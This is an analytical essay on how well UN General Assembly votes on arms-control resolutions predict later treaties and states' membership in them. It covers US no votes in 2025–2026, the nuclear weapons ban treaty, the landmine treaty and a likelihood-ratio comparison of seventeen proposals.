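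The Arms Trade Treaty had 117 parties in November 2025, according to a United Nations transcript of that autumn's debate. Cuba told the committee that the treaty favours exporting states, whose judgments about risk are subjective and open to political manipulation. Iran rejected the call to join partly because states had not adopted the treaty by consensus, which Iran and two other states had prevented.

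### American no votes in 2025

The American vote against the Arms Trade Treaty resolution in 2025 seems to be part of a wider opposition to that session's texts rather than a reversal specific to arms sales. In the Reaching Critical Will list of 63 texts, the United States, alone or with others, asked for a vote on all or part of 34. Many of these were nuclear texts that it has long opposed together with Britain and France, but on five texts it was the only state to ask for a vote. Two of the five concerned outer space, and the others concerned environmental standards in arms agreements, a committee on security in Central Africa, and the annual report of the Disarmament Commission, a UN discussion body to which every member state belongs.

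According to UN voting records, the United States cast the only vote against the text on environmental standards, which passed the committee 170-1-2, and the only vote against one on disarmament and development, which passed 172-1-1. It almost certainly also cast the only votes against the Disarmament Commission's report, which passed 168-1-0, and the Central African text, which passed 164-1-1. Texts like these last two had long been adopted without a vote.

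France, Britain and the United States issued joint explanations on the two texts about the environment and development. France and Britain then voted for both texts, while the United States voted against them. Because the three governments shared many of the same reservations, the American votes are better evidence of how readily the United States now votes no than of its view of the subject.

The United States gave some of its reasons in a speech on 3 November, according to an automatic UN transcript, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). It said it abstained on Japan's annual nuclear disarmament resolution because of several paragraphs, including ones on gender and on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for reducing poverty and improving health by 2030. The delegate said that both subjects appeared in many of the committee's texts and that a later statement would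 address them together. The delegate added that the abstention "in no way reflects on our steadfast commitment to our Japanese allies".

In the speech, the United States said that it shared the goal of better verification of nuclear disarmament, but gave cost as its reason for voting against a new group of experts on the subject. It also asked sponsors to put forward their nuclear texts every two or three years, to avoid "having the same contentious votes every year". These objections are not about weapons, so a government that holds them will vote no on texts about many subjects if they mention the development goals or create a new UN body.

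The resolution on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty passed the committee 172-1-4, with the United States casting the only vote against it. In the same speech, the United States gave a substantive reason for this vote, saying that it was not currently pursuing ratification of the treaty. A few days earlier, Trump had announced that he had ordered the resumption of nuclear weapons testing. This vote therefore deserves more weight than the ones on the environment or Central Africa, even though it belongs to the same wave of no votes.

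### The small-arms vote of 2026

The United States went further the next year. On 29 October 2026 it voted against six of the eight draft resolutions on conventional weapons that the First Committee approved, as 日本時事新聞 reported from the UN's account of the meeting. One of the six was on autonomous weapons, and the table compares the other five with the committee's votes in 2025.

| Subject | 2025 committee | 2026 committee | Against in 2026 |
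|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit trade in small arms | without a vote | 178-1-0 | United States |
| Improvised explosive devices | no resolution | 176-1-2 | United States |
| Arms Trade Treaty | 148-1-24 | 151-1-25 | United States |
| Cluster munitions | 131-2-41 | 138-1-38 | United States |
| Landmines | 154-1-23 | 158-2-20 | United States and Russia |

The small-arms resolution is the most surprising entry. It calls on states to carry out a programme of action against the illicit trade that they agreed in 2001, which is a political document, not a treaty. The UN's account gives no reason for the American vote. The 2026 text contains at least two things the United States had complained about elsewhere: plans for further UN meetings in 2028 and 2030, and a reference to sustainable development.

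The United States also had an older objection, about ammunition. When it joined the consensus on the resolution in 2021, it said that it remained concerned about the substance, according to IANSA's *Update 4 UNGA First Committee 2021* (2021), a bulletin from a network of groups campaigning against gun violence. The American delegate said the country had maintained for twenty years that the programme of action did not cover ammunition. If ammunition was the reason for the vote in 2026, the United States had become more willing to stand alone but had not changed its view of the subject.

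The United States had cast the only vote against the small-arms resolution before, in December 2008, during the last weeks of the Bush administration. The plenary adopted it by 181 votes to 1, with no abstentions. The president's party doesn't fully explain this opposition, because Trump's first administration let the resolution pass without a vote in 2018.

The United States did not oppose every arms text in 2026. On the day of the small-arms vote, it let a second text, on helping states curb the illicit trade and collect weapons, pass without a vote. In November, The New Indian Express reported two opponents of the draft on regional arms control, and the United States was not one of them.

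### The issue or the government?

The most useful check on a changed vote is to see what else the state changed at the same session. When the United States switched its vote on arms sales in autumn 2009, it also began voting for the resolution on the nuclear test ban and co-sponsored Japan's nuclear disarmament text for the first time. These changes reflected a new president's attitude to arms control in general, which later presidents could reverse. The United States has still ratified neither the test ban nor the Arms Trade Treaty.

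But the 2009 switch differed from those of 2025 and 2026 in that Clinton named a condition that applied to this treaty alone and that the sponsors could meet. The sponsors of the 2026 small-arms text received no comparable offer. A state that says what it wants from a negotiation probably intends to take part, so the 2009 switch was good evidence that a treaty would follow, though poor evidence that the United States would join it.

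China's change was more durable than the American one. It came without a change of ruling party or any general shift in how China voted on nuclear weapons or space. China supported the final conference in 2012, abstained on the treaty in 2013 over the way the Assembly adopted it, and has voted yes in the later roll calls. It joined the treaty six years after the first of those roll calls and co-sponsored the resolution in 2025. A forecaster in 2014 would have been right to take the Chinese vote more seriously than the American one, though one case is not enough for a rule and rivalry with Washington may have influenced the timing.

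### How much a changed vote should move a forecast

The value of a no vote depends on how often the government votes no anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government determined to stay out of a treaty votes against it nine times in ten, and that a government willing to join does so one time in ten. A forecaster who started at 50 percent should then respond to a no vote by raising the chance that the state stays out to 90 percent:

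0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90 percent

Now suppose that the government dislikes UN resolutions so much that it would vote no seven times in ten even on a treaty it was willing to join. The same vote should move the forecast much less:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 56 percent

The United States was close to the second situation in October 2026, when it opposed six of eight resolutions on one day. Its no vote on the Arms Trade Treaty added little to what was already clear from the 2019 letter, and its no vote on small arms is almost no evidence of whether it would accept a future agreement on them. Because it votes no so often, its rarer yes votes have become more informative than they used to be.

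After a general switch, it is fairly safe to predict that the same government will vote the same way next year and do little to help with negotiations or their costs. The prediction applies only while that government is in office. The Arms Trade Treaty took more than six years from the first resolution to adoption, longer than a four-year presidential term, so the administration that first votes on a proposal may not be the one that decides whether to sign the treaty.

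## Does a state's vote predict whether that state will join?

A forecaster can partly adjust for a government that votes no on almost everything by estimating its usual position. Political scientists estimate these positions from thousands of votes, and the results help explain which states join a treaty. But a state's usual position leaves out much of what matters about a particular weapon, and states that vote for a treaty often don't join it. Half of the states that voted in 2016 to negotiate the nuclear ban are parties today, while none of the states that voted no has even signed it.

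### One position from thousands of votes

In 2017 Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten published what has become the standard method for General Assembly votes. It places each country at one point on a line for each year. Countries that usually vote with the United States have high numbers and its regular opponents have low ones. The model assumes that a country's support for a resolution depends on its position and on chance:

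support = (weight × position) + chance

Each resolution has its own weight, which is large if the vote divides America's friends from its critics, near zero if it does not, and negative if the critics vote in favour. The chance term covers everything else and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. Each resolution also has two thresholds. A country votes yes if its support is above the upper threshold, no if it is below the lower one, and abstains in between. A computer then finds the positions, weights and thresholds that best fit the recorded votes.

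Suppose a disarmament resolution has a weight of −1 and thresholds at −1 and 0. A country at −1 has an average support of 1, so the model gives it an 84 percent chance of voting yes, 14 percent of abstaining and 2 percent of voting no. A country at +2 has an average support of −2, so its chances of voting yes and no are swapped.

Comparing different years is harder because a country may vote differently when the Assembly adopts harsher texts, even if the country's position hasn't changed. Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten therefore give a resolution that returns with the same content the same weight and thresholds each year, so changes in the votes on it count as changes in the countries' positions.

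The method ignores absent states and resolutions adopted without a vote. It also works poorly for a weapon like the landmine. The states outside the landmine treaty include the United States and Israel, near one end of the line, and Cuba, North Korea and Syria, near the other, while most of the countries between them joined. No choice of weight can reproduce that pattern, because the formula only allows support to rise or fall steadily along the line. The formula treats the effect of a mined border with a hostile neighbour as chance, although that border may be the most useful thing to know about the country.

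Researchers can reduce this problem by using votes on a single subject. *Regional socialization and disarmament preferences* (2024) compares positions that Voeten estimated from nuclear votes with what states said in 2022 at the first meeting of the nuclear ban treaty's parties. The correlation across 53 observations was 0.72, so the votes account for about half of the variation in the statements (0.72² = 0.52).

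To measure the statements, the researchers collected 130 of them from that meeting and the next one in 2023. All but six came from states. A program called Wordfish placed the speakers on a line using only how often each of them used each word:

expected uses of a word = exp(a + b + w × p)

Here *a* adjusts for the length of the statement, and *b* adjusts for how common the word is. The speaker's position is *p*, and *w* measures how strongly the word separates one group of speakers from another. Speakers at one end often used words such as "Russia", "verification" and "NPT", which the researchers interpret as reflecting an older view of disarmament as a security problem. Speakers at the other end talked about the planet, survival and Tlatelolco, the treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America.

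Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland were closest to the security end, and all five attended only as observers. But Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and Thailand, all parties to the treaty, were also on the security side. A government can therefore join the treaty even if it talks about disarmament somewhat like the governments that refuse to join.

The researchers then tested what explained the 2022 positions. Belonging to a nuclear-weapon-free zone, a region whose states have agreed by treaty to keep the weapons out, moved a state towards the humanitarian end. The effect was strongest in Latin America, weaker in Africa and absent or reversed elsewhere. How often a state voted with the United States across all subjects had no significant effect. That result would probably be different if every country had spoken, because most allies under US nuclear protection, the states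 an alliance influences most, stayed away from the meeting.

### Ten years after the vote on the nuclear ban

The table combines the UN General Assembly roll call of 23 December 2016 with the treaty's membership in December 2026. The treaty still had 101 parties and signatories when the review conference met, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). Four of them, the Cook Islands, the Holy See, Niue and Palestine, cannot vote in the Assembly, which leaves 97 that can.

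| Plenary vote in 2016 | States | Parties | Signed only | Neither | Share that are parties | Share that at least signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 113 | 56 | 21 | 36 | 50 percent | 68 percent |
| Abstained | 13 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 8 percent | 15 percent |
| No | 35 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| Absent | 32 | 14 | 4 | 14 | 44 percent | 56 percent |
| All | 193 | 71 | 26 | 96 | 37 percent | 50 percent |

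Overall, 37 percent of UN members became parties. Knowing how a state voted would have raised its estimated chance of joining to 50 percent if it voted yes and lowered it to almost zero if it voted no. Excluding the three NATO members whose yes votes were probably mistakes raises the share of yes voters that are parties only to 51 percent.

The absent states joined nearly as often as the yes voters, mainly because they were supporters who had left before Christmas. *UN votes to outlaw nuclear weapons in 2017* (Mello and Williams-Mello, 2016) lists how countries voted in committee that October, when attendance was much higher. Comparing that list with the December vote shows that at least 21 of the 32 states absent in December had voted yes in October.

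The committee vote also shows that some abstentions came from indecision. Of the sixteen states that abstained in October, Guyana and Vanuatu switched to yes in December, and both are now parties. Guyana signed and ratified on the first day it could. A state that abstains twice has probably made up its mind. Of the thirteen that abstained in the plenary, only Nicaragua has joined, and only Sudan has signed without joining.

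### Allies and neighbours

A no vote may predict so well only because it identifies states that depend on nuclear weapons, which a forecaster could have listed without any vote. *Why do states commit to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons?* (Mathy 2023) makes it possible to check this. The study covers all 197 states that can join, as of February 2023, when 68 had ratified the treaty and another 27 had signed it. Joining would seem to weaken national security for 44 of them: the nine with nuclear weapons and 35 under the protection of the United States or Russia.

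Thirty of the 35 states that voted no in the 2016 plenary are on that list. The other five are Andorra, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Micronesia, Monaco and Serbia. Among the 149 UN members that are not on the list, 71 percent of those that voted yes have at least signed the treaty, compared with two of the twelve that abstained or voted no. So the vote did add some information beyond the list, though twelve states are a small sample.

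An informed observer in 2016 could have predicted which states would sign almost as well from a list of alliances as from the roll call. Predicting that every state would sign except those with nuclear weapons or a nuclear protector is right for 137 of the 193 UN members, or 71 percent. Predicting that every state would sign except those that voted no or abstained is right for 141, or 73 percent. Excluding the states in either group is right for 145, or 75 percent.

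Neither rule separates the yes voters that joined from those that did not, but a country's region helps. Twenty-eight Latin American and Caribbean states voted yes in the plenary, and 22 of them are parties. Seventeen Arab League members also voted yes, but only Comoros has become a party, and just three others have signed. Egypt has long resisted new commitments of this kind while Israel remains outside the NPT, and several of Egypt's neighbours probably take the same view.

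Mathy studied this regional pattern by dividing nearly all states into 14 groups, most of them based on trade or political organisations. Yonatan Lupu had found in 2016 that close trading partners tend to behave similarly towards treaties, which supported the use of trade groups. Mathy measured regional pressure as the share of a state's fellow group members that signed or joined before the treaty entered into force. Nine of Jamaica's twelve partners in the Caribbean Community had done so, a share of 0.75. Mathy counted any share above 0.57 as substantial pressure.

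The other factors were whether a state had joined a nuclear-weapon-free zone and whether it had at least one organisation belonging to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), the main campaign for the ban. Mathy used qualitative comparative analysis to look for combinations of these factors that nearly always went with commitment to the treaty. This technique scores each state from 0 to 1 on each factor and on the outcome. A state scored 1 for commitment if it had ratified the treaty, 0.67 if it had only signed, and 0.33 if it had only voted to adopt the text in 2017.

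States tended to commit if they faced regional pressure, belonged to a zone and had neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear protector. Of the 83 states with this combination, 70 had at least signed. Its consistency, which measures how reliably the combination went with commitment, was 0.85 out of 1. Its coverage, the proportion of all commitment it accounted for, was 0.60.

The result for staying out was stronger. None of the nuclear-armed or protected states outside a nuclear-weapon-free zone had committed, which gives a consistency of 1. Of the 44 states on the list, only Kazakhstan had ratified. It has a security guarantee from Russia but belongs to the Central Asian zone. Kyrgyzstan, which also has a Russian guarantee and belongs to that zone, signed in 2025.

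Mathy also ran a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the probability of ratifying when the others stay the same. Regional pressure and membership of a zone significantly raised that probability, and dependence on nuclear weapons lowered it. Having an ICAN partner made no significant difference, but well over 400 of ICAN's 650 partners were in the United States or allied countries, where joining was least likely, so this result doesn't show that campaigning is useless.

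The finding about regional pressure is harder to interpret. Neighbours often share enemies, trading partners and a history of colonial rule or nuclear testing, so they may all join a treaty without putting any pressure on one another. The calculation also treats the same early signatures as both a source of pressure and a result of it. Jamaica's signature counts as pressure on Barbados, and is itself explained partly by the signatures of Jamaica's other neighbours. A forecaster in 2016 could not have used the measure, because no one had signed yet.

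Events since 2023 provide a better test. The combination wrongly classed thirteen states as already committed. Three of them have since committed. The Bahamas signed in 2023, Solomon Islands joined in 2024 and Tonga joined in July 2026. Of the 89 other states that had neither signed nor joined, only Gabon, Kyrgyzstan and Sri Lanka have since done either. The rates are 23 percent for the first group and 3 percent for the second, which is encouraging for the model even with so few cases.

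### Yes voters with something to lose

Singapore voted yes in 2016 and took part in the negotiations, but abstained on the finished treaty. It had asked for wording that would let each state decide whether ships carrying nuclear weapons could pass through its territory, as the treaty for Southeast Asia's nuclear-weapon-free zone does, but the other negotiators refused. Singapore has let the United States use its naval bases under a 2005 agreement, so an unclear rule on transit could have caused trouble with an important partner. Singapore is not a formal US ally, so a forecast based on alliances and the 2016 vote would have missed this problem.

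Argentina voted for the negotiations and then for the treaty, but since 2018 it has abstained on the annual resolution calling on states to join. It told the Assembly in 2019 that it was "analyzing the impact of the treaty". Beatrice Fihn, who then led ICAN, blamed American pressure and expected Argentina to sign eventually. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor now lists Argentina as opposed, along with only two other states in the Americas, the United States and Canada. The Monitor lists the Marshall Islands, which also voted yes, as undecided. The United States tested nuclear weapons there and is now responsible for the islands' defence.

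Other yes voters have had no obvious reason to wait. Gabon voted for the treaty in 2017 and for the annual resolutions that followed. According to Ban Monitor's *Gabon*, the country's policies already complied with every prohibition, so it could join without changing them. Yet it did not sign until September 2026, and it has not ratified. A busy parliament and a small foreign ministry with more urgent work are probably bigger obstacles for such a country than nuclear policy.

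### Years of yes votes on landmines

The landmine treaty allows a longer test, because the Assembly has voted on a resolution supporting it nearly every year since 1997. Estonia, Papua New Guinea, Bhutan, Finland, Oman and Sri Lanka all voted yes for years before joining the treaty between 2004 and 2017. Tonga, which also supported the resolution, joined in June 2025, about a year before it joined the nuclear ban.

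These countries joined for reasons that had little to do with their votes, which had barely changed. Finland's government decided in 2004 to join in 2012, which gave it time to replace its mines with other weapons. Sri Lanka voted yes while its army was using mines in a civil war and joined in 2017, eight years after the war ended. Estonia and Finland have since left the treaty because of Russia, which their long records of yes votes did not predict.

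Several other states have voted yes for many years without joining, including Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Mongolia, Morocco, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Armenia has said that it cannot join unless Azerbaijan does, and Azerbaijan long made joining depend on a settlement of their conflict. Georgia has pointed to the regions it doesn't control, and Morocco to Western Sahara. The ten states that abstained in 1996 gave much the same reasons. China, one of those ten, began voting for the annual resolution in 2005 but has kept its mines.

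Egypt, India, Myanmar and the United States moved in the opposite direction. They voted yes in 1996, when the resolution called for negotiations, but abstained once it called on states to join the resulting treaty. Supporting negotiations is different from supporting membership, and the later vote better predicted what these four states would do.

Yes voters have also been much slower to join the nuclear ban than they were to join the landmine treaty. Nine years after opening for signature, the landmine treaty had about 150 parties, twice as many as the nuclear ban has now. The landmine treaty offered its members help with clearing mines and treating victims, and many governments had mines in their own territory. Supporters of the nuclear ban were already bound by the NPT and gained little by joining quickly.

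### When a yes vote has a price

Voting yes is easy for a government when it would not have to change its conduct, no important partner objects, and it needs no domestic approval. All three conditions held for most of the 113 states that voted yes in December 2016.

A state risks more by voting yes when the ally that protects it votes no, so such a vote is better evidence that the state will join than an ordinary yes, though still far from conclusive. Russia voted against the nuclear ban, while Kazakhstan and Tajikistan, which both have Russian security guarantees, voted for it. Kazakhstan ratified in 2019, but Tajikistan has not signed. Kazakhstan also had another reason to support the ban, since the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons on its territory for forty years.

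Helping to draft a resolution is another sign of commitment. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led the drafting of the 2016 resolution, according to an ICAN statement reproduced by Mello and Williams-Mello. All six signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature, and all but Brazil have ratified it. Adding a name to the list of sponsors is much easier, and for landmines it predicted joining no better than a yes vote did.

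As with the Brussels declaration on landmines, a state's signature predicted whether it would join much better than its vote did. Forty-two of the states that signed the nuclear ban on the first day, more than four in five, have ratified it, compared with half of the states that voted yes. Indonesia took seven years to ratify and Ghana took eight, while Brazil, Algeria and six other first-day signatories still have not ratified after nine.

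## Across all the cases, how well do majorities and abstentions predict treaties?

A state's vote on a resolution gives some idea of whether it will join a later treaty, if there is one. In a rough comparison of seventeen proposals, including both successes and failures, the size of the majority did not predict whether a treaty would follow. A decision by the Assembly to start negotiations was a better predictor, although only three cases support that.

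No published study seems to test the question directly. In *External Threats, Internal Threats, and State Support for Arms Control*, Risse (2022) hand-coded 1,178 arms resolutions to measure how strongly states support arms control, not to see whether treaties followed. The nearest comparison of successes and failures concerns the Antarctic Treaty, whose members also decide by consensus. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) examined 366 proposals that governments had submitted to those members since 1991. The members adopted changes to existing arrangements considerably more often than new arrangements, and they usually deferred new proposals they disliked instead of recording a refusal. *Attention shapes collective decisions for the Antarctic global commons* (2026) predicts which subjects the next agreements will cover, based on the papers governments submit, but not whether a particular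 proposal will pass. The tables below are therefore an original compilation, and another researcher could reasonably code some rows differently.

### Five more treaties

The NPT grew out of resolution 2028 of November 1965, which contained guidelines for negotiating it, according to Security Council Report's *A/RES/2028 (XX)*. The Assembly adopted the resolution by 93 votes to 0, with 5 abstentions. *U.N. General Assembly Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1966) lists the abstainers as Cuba, France, Guinea, Pakistan and Romania. All but Pakistan have since joined the treaty, though France did not join until 1992. India voted for the resolution but has never joined the treaty.

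A year later, a second resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1966), passed by 97-2-3. Negotiators had finished the treaty text by June 1968, and the General Assembly's resolution *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968) passed by 95-4-21. The yes share had dropped from 95 to 79 percent, but the treaty entered into force two years later.

The seabed treaty keeps nuclear weapons off the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted a joint draft in October 1969, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Fourteen months later, the UN General Assembly approved the final text by 104 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions (*Treaty on the Prohibition of the Emplacement of Nuclear Weapons*, 1970). France abstained and never joined the treaty.

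Biological and chemical weapons were at first negotiated as a single subject. Tuzmukhamedov, in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, describes a 1966 resolution followed by five years of argument about whether to keep the two together. In 1971 negotiators agreed to deal with biological weapons first. The United States and the Soviet Union introduced identical drafts on 5 August, and the Assembly approved the convention that December by 110 votes to none, with one abstention. The Conference on Disarmament did not finish the chemical weapons convention until 1992. The Assembly endorsed it without a vote, and it entered into force in 1997.

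Supporters of a complete ban on nuclear tests waited longest. The UN General Assembly passed *Urgent need for suspension of nuclear and thermonuclear tests* (1965) by 92 votes to 1, with 14 abstentions (86 percent in favor), but no complete ban followed for three decades. In December 1993 the annual resolution finally passed without a vote. Johnson, in *The Arms Control Agenda at the UN*, took this to mean that the nuclear powers were ready to give a test ban a chance. India blocked the finished text in the Conference on Disarmament in 1996, so the treaty's supporters took it to the Assembly, which adopted it that September, but thirty years later it is still not in force.

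### The coding rules

Each row of the table is one global treaty that Assembly resolutions have called for. The table includes only treaties first proposed in 2016 or earlier, so that no proposal counts as a failure only because it is new. It excludes regional treaties. It also excludes the resolution on the Declaration of the Indian Ocean as a Zone of Peace, which passed 133-3-45 in 2021, because that resolution mainly calls for implementing an existing declaration.

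For each proposal that became a treaty, the table lists the vote that opened negotiations or, if there was none, the vote on the main request for a treaty before a text existed. The exceptions are the seabed, biological and chemical rows, marked with an asterisk, which list votes on finished texts. Those votes came too late to predict the treaties, so they do not count in any test of whether votes predict treaties.

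Most of the failed proposals come up every year. For these six, the table uses the votes from December 2018, when UNODA recorded a count for all of them and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had not yet changed how states treated Russia's proposals. Two others were not on the agenda that year, so the table uses the 1965 vote for general and complete disarmament, a plan to abolish nearly all armed forces, and the 2008 vote for a ban on inventing new weapons of mass destruction.

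The capable states in each row are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and India, except that rows from before October 1971 omit China, because the government in Taipei then held its seat. Each of the six had or could soon have built most of the weapons in the table. Using a fixed list prevents anyone from choosing the states to fit the result, but it omits some states that matter for a particular weapon, such as Pakistan for fissile material.

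A proposal has a mandate if the Assembly started the negotiations or set their terms. The forum rule is the rule under which negotiations began, even if the text later stalled and the Assembly revived it with a vote. The last column shows how many of the six are parties as of December 2026.

| Proposal and year of vote | Plenary vote | Yes share | Six powers voting yes | Mandate | Forum rule | Adopted | In force | Six powers bound |
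|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons in orbit, 1963 | without a vote | none | none | no | consensus | 1966 | 1967 | 6 |
| Spread of nuclear weapons, 1965 | 93-0-5 | 95 percent | 4 of 5 | yes | consensus | 1968 | 1970 | 5 |
| Seabed, 1970* | 104-2-2 | 96 percent | not counted | no | consensus | 1970 | 1972 | 5 |
| Biological weapons, 1971* | 110-0-1 | 99 percent | not counted | no | consensus | 1971 | 1975 | 6 |
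| Chemical weapons, 1992* | without a vote | none | none | no | consensus | 1992 | 1997 | 6 |
| Nuclear test ban, 1993 | without a vote | none | none | no | consensus | 1996 | no | not in force |
| Landmines, 1996 | 155-0-10 | 94 percent | 4 of 6 | no | voting | 1997 | 1999 | 2 |
| Arms trade, 2009 | 151-1-20 | 88 percent | 3 of 6 | yes | consensus | 2013 | 2014 | 3 |
| Nuclear weapons ban, 2016 | 113-35-13 | 70 percent | 0 of 6 | yes | voting | 2017 | 2021 | 0 |
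| General and complete disarmament, 1965 | 102-0-6 | 94 percent | at least 3 of 5 | no | consensus | no | no | 0 |
| New weapons of mass destruction, 2008 | 175-1-1 | 99 percent | 5 of 6 | no | consensus | no | no | 0 |
| Arms race in space, 2018 | 178-2-0 | 99 percent | 5 of 6 | no | consensus | no | no | 0 |
| No first placement in space, 2018 | 128-12-40 | 71 percent | 3 of 6 | no | consensus | no | no | 0 |
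| Fissile material, 2018 | 182-1-5 | 97 percent | at least 4 of 6 | no | consensus | no | no | 0 |
| Ban on using nuclear weapons, 2018 | 124-50-13 | 66 percent | 2 of 6 | no | consensus | no | no | 0 |
| Promise not to use nuclear weapons on states without them, 2018 | 125-0-58 | 68 percent | 2 of 6 | no | consensus | no | no | 0 |
| Convention to eliminate nuclear weapons, 2018 | 138-32-17 | 74 percent | 2 of 6 | no | consensus | no | no | 0 |

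### What the counts show

A likelihood ratio compares how common a feature is among proposals that became treaties with how common it is among those that did not. A ratio of 1 means the feature does not help tell the two groups apart, and a ratio of 3 means it is three times as common among the proposals that became treaties.

Small samples easily produce absurd results. All three proposals with a mandate became treaties, which would suggest that a mandate never fails, and none of the failures had one, so the ratio would require dividing by zero. A standard correction is to replace k cases out of n with (k + 1) / (n + 2), as if there had been one more case of each kind. For mandates the calculation is:

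share of treaties with a mandate = (3 + 1) / (9 + 2) = 0.36

share of failures with a mandate = (0 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.10

likelihood ratio = 0.36 / 0.10 = 3.6

The same correction puts the chance that a proposal with a mandate becomes a treaty at (3 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 80 percent. The next table applies the correction to every feature. The first four rows use the twelve proposals that had a recorded vote before there was a text, and the last two use all seventeen.

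| Feature | Treaties with it, without it | Failures with it, without it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a treaty with it | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes share of at least 90 percent | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 1.0 | 38 percent | 38 percent |
| Abstentions above 10 percent | 1, 3 | 2, 6 | 1.1 | 40 percent | 36 percent |
| More than half of the six powers vote yes | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 1.0 | 38 percent | 38 percent |
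| None of the six powers votes no | 3, 1 | 3, 5 | 1.7 | 50 percent | 25 percent |
| The Assembly gives a mandate | 3, 6 | 0, 8 | 3.6 | 80 percent | 44 percent |
| The forum allows voting | 2, 7 | 0, 8 | 2.7 | 75 percent | 47 percent |

A yes share of at least 90 percent was equally common among the failures and the treaties. Changing the threshold doesn't make a large majority a good predictor of a treaty. At 85 percent the ratio is 1.3, because the arms trade vote counts as a large majority. At 95 percent it falls to 0.4, because the only three proposals above that line, on fissile material, the arms race in space and new weapons of mass destruction, all failed.

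Large majorities are too common to distinguish one proposal from another. When the Assembly passed 48 arms resolutions on one day in November 2000, the Arms Control Association's *United Nations Passes Arms Control Resolutions* found that almost every tally was overwhelmingly in favour. Counting the 1963 and 1993 resolutions, which passed without a vote, as large majorities raises the ratio only to 1.25.

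The number of abstentions predicted treaties just as poorly. Fifty-eight states abstained on the promise not to use nuclear weapons against states without them, and none voted no. The arms trade proposal also had many abstentions, but it became a treaty.

Mandates seem to predict treaties better, but three cases could easily mislead. If three mandates had been assigned at random among the seventeen proposals, all three would have gone to proposals that later became treaties about one time in eight. The same calculation for the two forums that allowed voting gives about one time in four.

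The percentages are also too high for any new proposal, because nine of the seventeen rows are treaties and far fewer than half of all proposals succeed. The likelihood ratio is less affected by this. A forecaster who gave a new proposal a 10 percent chance before learning of a mandate would multiply the starting odds of 1 to 9 by the ratio of 3.6 and get 29 percent, not 80 percent.

### Adoption is easier to get than the powers

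The forum matters in opposite ways for adoption and membership. Six treaties that began under a consensus rule are in force, and the six powers hold 31 of the 36 possible memberships. In the two treaties whose negotiators could vote, they hold 2 of 12, which are Britain's and France's memberships in the landmine treaty.

Consensus has become much harder to reach, however. No treaty in the table has got through a consensus forum from start to finish since the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992. Objections at the last stage blocked consensus on both the test ban and the Arms Trade Treaty, so the Assembly adopted the texts by a vote. Johnson (1997), in *The CD Agenda and Future Work*, described the Conference on Disarmament as in deep crisis after little more than a year without negotiations. The Conference has not produced a treaty since.

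The six powers' votes are a better guide to which of them will join a treaty than to whether one will be concluded. These states cast 23 recorded votes on non-proliferation, landmines, the arms trade and the nuclear ban, and their later choices divide as follows.

| Vote by one of the six powers | Votes | Later joined | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 11 | 7 | 62 percent |
| Abstained | 8 | 2 | 30 percent |
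| No | 4 | 0 | 17 percent |

The two abstainers that later joined were France, which entered the NPT 27 years after its vote, and China, which joined the Arms Trade Treaty 11 years after its vote. An abstention by a major power was therefore a fairly good sign that it would stay out for at least a decade. All four no votes were on the nuclear ban, so the last row describes only one treaty. Four yes votes were not followed by joining the treaty. Three were cast by the United States and India on conventional weapons, and the fourth was India's 1965 vote for non-proliferation.

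Entry into force depended on each treaty's requirements. Eight of the nine are in force. The exception is the test ban, which needs ratification by 44 named states and has not entered into force despite large votes for resolutions supporting it. UNODA's *The United Nations Disarmament Yearbook* (2022) gives the 2021 plenary count on the supporting resolution as 182-1-3.

### How much one case can change

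Resolution 2028 is the most doubtful entry in the mandate column. It called on an existing committee in Geneva to negotiate and set principles for the talks. India's resolution on nuclear use also asks a body in Geneva to negotiate, but only resolution 2028 is counted as a mandate, because it gave terms to negotiators who were ready to use them. A stricter coder could count neither, which would lower the likelihood ratio for mandates from 3.6 to 2.7.

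Leaving out regional treaties matters even more. In 2018 the Assembly decided, by 88-4-75, to hold a conference every year until Middle Eastern states agreed on a treaty to rid the region of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. That decision is a mandate, but no treaty has followed. Israel has stayed away, and the conference decides by consensus. Including this case would lower the ratio for mandates from 3.6 to 2.0. If resolution 2028 were also counted as having no mandate, the ratio would be 1.5, lower than the ratio for having no opponent among the six powers.

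The Middle East conference was the only one of these mandates with a yes share below 60 percent, but its weak majority probably doesn't explain the lack of a treaty. The annual resolution supporting a nuclear-weapon-free zone there passed by 178-1-2 in 2021, a yes share of 98 percent, and it has brought a treaty no closer. The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the denuclearization of Africa* (1965) had the same yes share, at 105-0-2, and the African treaty opened for signature in 1996 and entered into force in 2009. By then South Africa, the only African state to have built nuclear weapons, had dismantled them, whereas Israel has kept its own.

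Pakistan's absence from the list of six powers also affects the row for the fissile material proposal. Pakistan makes the material, has blocked the talks and voted no, but the table codes the proposal as having no opponent among the powers. If Pakistan counts as a capable state for that row alone, the ratio for having no opponent among the powers rises from 1.7 to 2.2. The change is sensible, but a fixed list is meant to prevent changes made after seeing the outcome.

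### Sponsors, trends and who votes no

After the 1996 session, Johnson set out a rule of thumb that diplomats had long used to interpret these votes. By that rule, the number of yes votes matters less than which states sponsor a text, which states vote against it, and how its support compares with earlier years.

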